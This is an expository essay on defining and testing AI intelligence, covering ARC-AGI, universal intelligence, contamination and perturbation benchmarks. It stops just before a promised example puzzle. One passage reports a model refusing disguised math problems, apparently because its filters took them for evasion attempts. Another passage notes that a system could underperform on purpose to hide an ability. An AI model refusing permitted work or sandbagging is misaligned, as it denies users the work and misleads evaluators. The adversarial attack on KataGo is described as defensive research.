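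The formula is hardest to apply to language models. *Pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, happens before anyone gives the model a particular task, so it could count as either priors or experience. The choice matters even though the formula adds the two together, because it counts priors once but counts information as experience each time the model receives it, until the model absorbs it. Suppose a model picks up 0.3 of a solution during pretraining, but only the tenth time it receives the information. The formula counts this as 0.3 if pretraining is treated as priors and 3 if it is treated as experience.

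Chollet's definitions don't settle what counts as experience. For simplicity, he assumes that a learner starts every task with only its built-in priors, though he says the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime. *PotARCin* (2026), a study that uses Chollet's puzzles, counts only the few worked examples that come with each puzzle as experience. This rule works for comparing how models learn from those examples, but it treats a model trained on a million similar puzzles as having no more experience than one that has never seen any.

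People also start with some prior knowledge. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only a little information, mostly basic assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and space, and he wants tests to assume only these. Such tests may still be unfair to machines. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that even abstract tests of learning efficiency favour human priors. An exact comparison would also have to account for what adults have learned from years of seeing and handling things.

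Finally, a user may care about a system's skill and not about how the system acquired it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's tests, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. A system that did every office job well but needed a thousand times as much training as a person would not qualify, though its owner might still be satisfied with it. Chollet accepted in a 2024 remark, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that a system does not need intelligence to be useful across known, fixed scenarios. Learning efficiency becomes important to the owner when the work changes, because someone then has to pay for more training.

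Users may also care about other kinds of efficiency. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk, and leaves it to others to add them to the formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt his puzzles, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to equating intelligence with learning efficiency. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could answer that adults have more skill and knowledge, which he deliberately separates from intelligence, but that departs from how people ordinarily use the word. Chen also imagines one student who learns quickly at first and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but overtakes the first near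 the end. Chollet would compare how efficiently they reach a fixed level of skill. This determines which student is more efficient, but the answer may change if the evaluator sets a different level.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already used shortest-program length to define machine intelligence, but they took the opposite view of bought skill. Their measure is

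$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

where $\pi$ is an agent and $E$ here is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, subject to a limit on total reward. $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

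The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

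Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess counts for little in the measure, and the machine fails at nearly everything else. It would rank below a crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. Chollet also gives Deep Blue a low score, but for its built-in knowledge rather than its narrowness.

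Chollet would give little credit to a gigantic lookup table with good answers for an enormous range of environments. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They also leave computing resources out of their measure, arguing that a rat with human-level learning would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed still affects their measure indirectly, since an agent that takes longer to work out an environment may collect less reward there.

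Their indifference to the table is reasonable for the ideal measure, which covers every environment in $E$. There would be little that an agent couldn't do if it did well in nearly all of them. But a real test can include only a sample of environments, and a table prepared for that sample could get a perfect score and be useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter warn of a version of this problem, in which an agent might cheat by learning the order in which testers present the environments. A test based on their definition would therefore have to control for what agents and developers knew beforehand, as Chollet asks.

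Universal intelligence is also impossible to compute, for the same reason as Chollet's formula. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes how hard it is to build a practical test from it. The choice of programming language again matters, because it determines which environments count as simple. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and natural choices of language.

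Less natural choices of language can drastically affect even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI initially assigns each environment the weight it has in the formula. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "dogmatic" set of weights that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable routine, as long as the routine's expected rewards do not fall too close to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Since AIXI has the highest score by definition, a sufficiently strange choice of language would give the highest score to an agent that follows an arbitrary routine.

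Chollet rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale and argues that evaluators have to start from tasks that matter to people. The universal intelligence measure gives such tasks very little weight. A realistic kitchen would take a very long program to describe, so an agent's ability to make coffee in one would have almost no effect on its score.

### What No Free Lunch implies

Some critics thought universal intelligence was impossible because of the *No Free Lunch* theorems, results about learning and search published by David Wolpert and others in the 1990s. Suppose a program has learned from labelled photographs and now has to label two new ones as "cat" or "dog". There are four possible pairs of correct answers. If all four are equally likely, whatever the earlier photographs showed, then a guess of "cat, dog" gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and none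 right in the last. The average is one out of two, and every other guess has the same average. More generally, over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes, every learner labels 50% of unseen examples correctly on average.

This result depends on giving equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using the length of the shortest program that can produce a given string. At most one string in 512 has a program 10 or more bits shorter than the string itself, so a problem picked at random almost never has a pattern to learn. Real data, however, are full of patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still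 learned from them, although the data had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. The researchers' explanation is that real problems tend to be simple, meaning that short programs can describe them, and that neural networks favour simple solutions, so a single learner can do well in many fields.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out broad ability. Legg and Hutter can reply that their measure gives more weight to simple environments. Igel and Toussaint make a similar point about search problems in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When all problems in a set are equally likely, search methods perform equally well on average only if every reshuffling of a problem's values gives another problem in the set. Sets of problems found in practice are unlikely to have this property.

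The no-free-lunch theorems do imply that no learner does well in every possible world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that he never claimed all problems are equally likely in reality, but warns that denying this is not enough to justify any particular method. A method does well only if its assumptions match the problems it faces. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, conclude that many standard methods can still be justified, but only relative to assumptions the user supplies. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no set of assumptions works well in every situation.

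Chollet sees people's innate assumptions as the source of their ability to learn, but those assumptions suit some problems better than others. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task that resembles ordinary navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Because even human intelligence has such limits, Chollet ties every claim about general ability to a scope.

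Wolpert applies the same reasoning to testing. Suppose one scientist compares several learning methods on data they have not seen and picks the best performer, while a second scientist picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, both choices do equally well on new data. Hardly anyone would follow the second scientist, but according to Wolpert nobody has formally stated the assumption about the world that would justify the first scientist's choice. Contests with hidden test data rely on this assumption too. Held-out tasks prevent developers from raising their scores by preparing for the test, but a high score on them predicts success elsewhere only if the same ways of learning work on the other tasks.

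## Does success survive when the task is changed?

We can investigate what produced a score by changing the task in a way that someone with the ability would barely notice. A person who can add up prices can do it whether the customer is called Anna or Omar. If a system's score falls after such a change, there are three common explanations. The first is *contamination*, where the training data included the test questions or close copies, so the system may have remembered the answers. The second is *shortcut learning*, where a system relies on a surface cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right. For example, the cat-and-dog classifier might call any animal on a lawn a dog if most of the dogs in its training photographs were outdoors. The third is that the system has the ability but uses it unreliably, like a pupil who understands percentages but still makes slips.

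We can distinguish these explanations by the pattern of errors, but not by the size of the drop. Contamination helps only with the published questions, so a contaminated system should do worse on new questions of equal difficulty. A system that relies on a cue should make the mistakes that the cue leads to. A system with an unreliable ability should make mistakes on the original questions too, and more of them on longer tasks.

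### Games

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters fight each other. It practised against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years, using a small set of the game's more than 100 characters, and beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won over 99% of those games. But Chollet points out that players who were not champions needed only days to find strategies that beat it reliably. They played with the same rules and characters, but in ways that the system had rarely met in its practice games.

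Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured this kind of weakness with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and test them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did very well on those levels and much worse on new ones. The gap narrowed with more training levels, but it was substantial below about 4,000 levels and had not quite closed at 16,000. The team then built Procgen, a collection of 16 such games, where agents typically needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they did well on new ones.

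Training on more levels does not remove a cue that all the levels share. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far end of the level. When other researchers moved it, trained agents often ran past it to the end. They could still run and jump, but they had learned to go to the end rather than to the coin.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, show the same limit outside games. They trained a small neural network on points along a regular curve, leaving out one stretch. The network's average squared error was about 0.01 near the training points and 0.29 in the gap, where they think a person would easily continue the pattern.

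Go programs have a more surprising weakness, because they play far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program otherwise plays Go poorly. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo does not defend until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used the method to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

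A loss rate of 97% is too high to be explained by occasional slips. KataGo's judgement of which stones are safe works in ordinary positions but fails systematically in one unusual kind of position. In 2024 members of the same group tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won between 78% and 91% of games, mostly with other versions of the ring.

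### Freshly written problems

Unlike game programs, which have no answers to memorise, language models learn from internet text that may include the tests. GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, has been public since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and did not publish them at the time.

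The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder, so the team also tested people. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from each group of five problems, and they succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people did about equally well on both sets, solving an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

The largest drop on the new problems was about 8 percentage points, while the best models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Even models with clear drops had done more than memorize answers. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

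Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one model, Mixtral-8x22B, assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of all, yet their drops were similar. Contamination therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained models on problems that resemble the test, or chosen which version to release by its GSM8K score.

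The results for models from the French company Mistral suggest why the scores of stronger models did not drop. Mistral's largest model was the only one in the family without a gap. Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data of that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think the model had more likely become good enough at elementary reasoning that any remembered answers made little difference.

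### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which names and numbers could vary, produced 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot really reason and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

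This was a strong conclusion to draw from 100 original questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, fell from 96% to 92.7%, but a score of 96% on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The appendix to *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that critics had proposed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8.

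Długosz and colleagues also tried to find out why individual models failed. Each prompt included eight solved examples, and they changed how these were written:

- Phi-2's drop disappeared when the examples were computer code, so that a computer did the calculations. This suggests that it had set the problems up correctly but struggled with arithmetic.
- Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples began with a list of the known quantities. It had probably been losing track of which number belonged to what.
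- Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, dropped only with the original style of example, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from training data.

In the first two cases, the models seem to have the ability but use it unreliably, since they succeeded once they had help with one step. The last case is consistent with contamination or reliance on a surface cue. These are inferences from scores on small models, and changing the format may have had other effects. But the cases show that similar drops can have different causes, so we can't conclude from the average whether language models in general reason.

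### A detail that changes nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a detail that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

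When such details were added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small model Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra detail, generally did not bring the scores back up.

This is good evidence that the model relies on a surface cue, because it makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. In ordinary school problems, a phrase such as "but five of them" often means that something has to be subtracted, and the model subtracts here too. Random errors would be more varied. A weakness of the design is that Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give these problems to people. Pupils who expect every number in a school problem to matter might also subtract the five kiwis.

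The same study added one or two real steps to some problems, such as a discount on large phone bills. GPT-4o scored 88% with two extra steps. This result is weaker evidence about cues because the extra steps make the problems harder for anyone.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Changing a task's rules tests whether a system can apply a familiar procedure under new conditions, not just recall memorised answers. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 15 + 26 is 42 instead of 41. In another, they had to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. A third used a version of the programming language Python that counts positions in a list from one instead of zero.

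A model could fail an altered task just because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simple check for each task, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the altered rules. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

The models did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary base 10. GPT-4 also did best with altered guitar tunings when the tuning was popular. Success was more closely related to how often a rule appears in text than to how far it departs from the usual rule, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar examples.

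The models also had some general ability. Most of their scores under altered rules were better than chance, and models that did well on the ordinary task usually did better on the altered one. Giving them up to 16 solved examples narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered arithmetic but did not close it. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected that humans might also do worse at first and could adapt with enough time. That seems right for base 9, where most adults would be slow and make mistakes.

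Samothrakis and colleagues propose a benchmark that would go further and change the rules during play. A rook might start moving like a bishop, or a system trained on chess variants might have to play poker after seeing 5 to 10 demonstration games. The benchmark has no results so far.

### What newer models still get wrong

Stronger models now lose little of their score when a problem's names and numbers are changed. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and settings, including several from 2025, and found an average drop of 2.4 points on the GSM-Symbolic problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 1.3 at its medium reasoning setting, though the later GPT-5.1 lost 5.2. The average drop was 5.4 points on GSM-Plus, which has a wider mix of changes, including added irrelevant sentences.

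Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories while trying to keep the calculation and the answer the same. For example, a problem about a spreading plague became one about a rumour. Models scored an average of 4 points lower on the rewritten GSM8K problems than on the originals, and 13.5 points lower on the rewritten GSM-Plus problems than on the original GSM8K problems.

These larger drops probably overstate the weakness. The researchers filtered out many versions that three older models all solved, so the remaining ones were harder than a random selection. Some rewrites also changed more than the story. In one, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store and spends all but $11 on crackers and pretzels, so the answer is 1,088 pretzels. In another rewrite of the same problem, about baskets of fruit and vegetables, the shopper "spent $1100" and ends up with 1% of her money as change. Read literally,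 this gives 1,099 of the second item. A model that gave this answer would be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of the problem.

The same study offers better evidence that contamination persists. Some faulty rewrites had changed the numbers in a problem, yet models still gave the original answer, which they could not have calculated from the new text. Singh and colleagues also rewrote questions from three other benchmarks. Scores fell by about 5 points on one from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. Models that had memorised parts of the older tests would show this pattern, although the three benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty.

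Irrelevant details now cause less trouble too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and found that adding distracting information sharply reduced accuracy only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. Leading models can still lose accuracy when harder problems are altered. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples from competition problems, but selected examples do not show how common such failures are.

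Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the AIME, a demanding US school competition, and disguised the text in 13 ways. For example, they reversed words, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained the disguise in nearly every case. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some smaller models with downloadable weights lost around half.

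One of these disguises, which resembles Wu and colleagues' altered rules, replaced words with their opposites and stated the new meanings, so that "most" meant "least". All the models did fairly well on changes of this kind. But the mathematics stayed the same, so the result does not show how well they would do in base 9.

The biggest losses came from breaking words into separate letters. Gemini solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so the models probably had more trouble reading the problems than solving them. Golikov and colleagues consider the disguises easy for a person with pen and paper, but did not test this on people. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a length limit before finishing.

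A second experiment in the same study left the problems undisguised and asked models to solve several unrelated ones in a row. All five downloadable models could often solve the last problem, but they became less accurate on it as the number of earlier problems grew. Neither contamination nor a misleading cue explains this well, because the text of the last problem was the same each time. The leading commercial models were less affected.

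Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average loss of 52% in the disguised test, which ranks it among the weakest models, but most of its failures were refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. If so, the score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

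## Can a system have an ability and still fail the task?

People sometimes fail at things they are able to do. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Limits on memory and attention can cause errors even when competence is intact. Someone who has never learned Mandarin, by contrast, fails to understand it because they lack the knowledge.

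Psychologists rely on this distinction when they study infants. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know that things fall. Researchers therefore tested this knowledge with puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

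Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks for the same care with machines. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would not normally describe it that way, but the networks must pick from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

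In another case, people could recognise a photograph from a small piece of it, but their accuracy dropped abruptly when the piece shrank to a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, and the researchers inferred that human and machine vision work in fundamentally different ways. However, the researchers had selected the pieces to suit people. When another team selected pieces to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped abruptly. The networks still relied on different parts of the picture from people, but the difference was smaller than the first experiment suggested.

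### Succeeding if one tried

A woman who can swim will sink if someone ties her up and throws her into a lake. She still has the general ability to swim, but she can't use it while she is tied up. According to an old account in philosophy, people have an ability if trying would lead them to succeed. This account needs a condition about circumstances, because the woman would try and fail even though she has the ability.

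Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this account to AI. On their definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each word from the model's predictions. Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes, such as the occasional right answer from a program that produces random text.

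The clause about aims stands in for "trying" without assuming that a model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input to test whether an answer aims at the task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the answer aims at addition, it should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the + sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would also be right, but it would fail the first check. Testers discard the answers that fail these checks and measure how often the model succeeds on the rest.

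This procedure may excuse too many errors. Suppose a model answers the kiwi problem correctly, but subtracts five when the problem mentions that five kiwis were small. Because an irrelevant change altered its answer, the model would count as not trying to solve the problem. Testers would then discard an error that looks like good evidence against the model's ability. As a partial safeguard, Harding and Sharadin suggest being wary of crediting a model with an ability if it "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that testers may sometimes need to examine the model's internal workings.

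### Which conditions are suitable?

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained parameters, the values learned during training. They treat nearly everything else as background conditions, even how software splits text into chunks before the model processes it. One team significantly improved models' results on Chollet's puzzles by changing only how the text was split.

They regard the line between a model and its conditions as largely a convention. They propose counting whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model, and treating a model with very elaborate surrounding software as a new model. For practical purposes, the choice can depend on how people will use the system. Someone using a chatbot through a website can change the prompt but not the software behind it, so a success that depends on different software is of little use to them.

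### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A paper by Apple researchers caused a long argument about fair conditions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
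- In Checkers Jumping, two groups of $n$ checkers swap sides along a line, which takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Close to that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers concluded that such models do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

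Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Its clearest point was that the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. Lawsen also argued that the larger Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials.

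The argument about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, the chunks of text that models process. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks require only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, as some wrote they were doing. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40. A decision to shorten the answer would not explain such an early mistake.

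They also defended their ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam that bans software. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be reproducing it. That is a fair reason not to treat the program as proof of reasoning. But the program shows that the model can produce a working method, so its failure to list the moves can't show that it lacks one.

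### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length could not be the obstacle, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

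The longer puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back, and repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences work, and the solver has to find one. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

A model that makes occasional errors can still fail a long task. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99% of the time. It would complete all 31 moves for five disks in about 73% of attempts, the 255 moves for eight disks in about 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Its success rate would fall sharply even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation of why models fail at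 the puzzle. The study shuffled the disks' labels so that models could not recite a memorised solution, and found that accuracy declined as expected from small random errors adding up.

In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, some errors are consistent mistakes rather than slips. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers on each side. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 on each side. However, GPT-5.2 could solve some of its hard moves when it started a few moves earlier and reached them as part of a longer answer. Even a consistent mistake may therefore depend on how testers present the task.

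The dispute suggests the models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi but could not carry out the method reliably over hundreds of moves. Carrying out a long procedure is also an ability, so the Apple team found a real limitation, though a narrower one than its conclusion suggests. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

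### When does the helper supply the ability?

With enough help, a small model can complete a far longer Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to produce only the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

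If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, then the chance that the right answer wins is

$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $p=0.999$ and $k=3$, voting reduces the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, which is low enough for a million moves. But if $p$ is 0.4, voting lowers accuracy to 23%. Voting can make an existing ability more reliable but can't create one. The method works for Tower of Hanoi because the model's errors are scattered across different moves. When Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times.

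Voting fails on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, where the wrong answer is more common. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, instead has the model predict the next eight moves whenever its answers disagree, and combines the predictions from neighbouring positions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers on each side, while predicting each move in isolation failed beyond 11. The added software did not contain the right move, so it must have come from the model.

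A useful check is whether the helper could do the task without the model. Software that counts votes could not solve Tower of Hanoi on its own. The strategy in the prompt is a more serious form of help, because it determines every move. Meyerson and colleagues note that language models most often suggest this strategy when they aren't given one, so the model might have managed without it. But their experiment tested only whether the system could carry out a plan, and people had also divided the work into single moves. The success shows that the model and software together can execute a very long procedure, but it doesn't show that the model could organise one.

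Extra training is harder to judge because it changes the model. Firestone describes image networks that labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", while people called it a cat. Researchers then trained networks on images with altered textures, so that only shape was a reliable guide, and these networks called the same kind of picture a cat. Firestone concludes that such networks could always have used shape but had never needed to. The experiment shows that this type of network can learn to use shape. But because the second group of networks learned from a new training set, it can't show that the original networks already had the ability.

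A few training examples contain little information about a broad category of tasks, so if they turn a model's failure into reliable success across that category, the model probably already had most of the ability. If the model needs as many examples as an untrained model would, the training probably supplied the ability.

### Why failure proves less than success

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so testers can establish an ability by finding one set in which the model succeeds reliably, provided it isn't relying on memorised answers or a misleading cue. A failure is evidence only about the conditions they tried. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test. The dog can't read the questions, so its score isn't evidence that it has no intelligence.

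A model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability unless testers have tried hard to find that ability. They should vary the prompt and the *harness*, the software that feeds a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness affects scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 test, for example. Where possible, testers should also try further training. A system could also do badly on purpose, which would make its ability harder to find. If the ability is dangerous, reliable success may be too strict a requirement, since Harding and Sharadin point out that even one success can be a concern.

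Failure can still be strong evidence that a system lacks an ability when testers have removed the obvious obstacles to success. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak.

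## What have tests made of unfamiliar tasks shown?

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition of intelligence in 2019. Each of its puzzles has a different rule, and official scores come from held-out puzzles. ARC Prize released a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026, and the series is the longest-running attempt to measure broad generalisation with held-out tasks. AI systems did badly on each version at first. By November 2026 the best scored over 95% on all three, although on the newest version that score depends on the software around the model.

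### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new input. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Here is a small made-up puzzle in this style, with numbers in place of colours, where 0 is the black background and 5 is grey.

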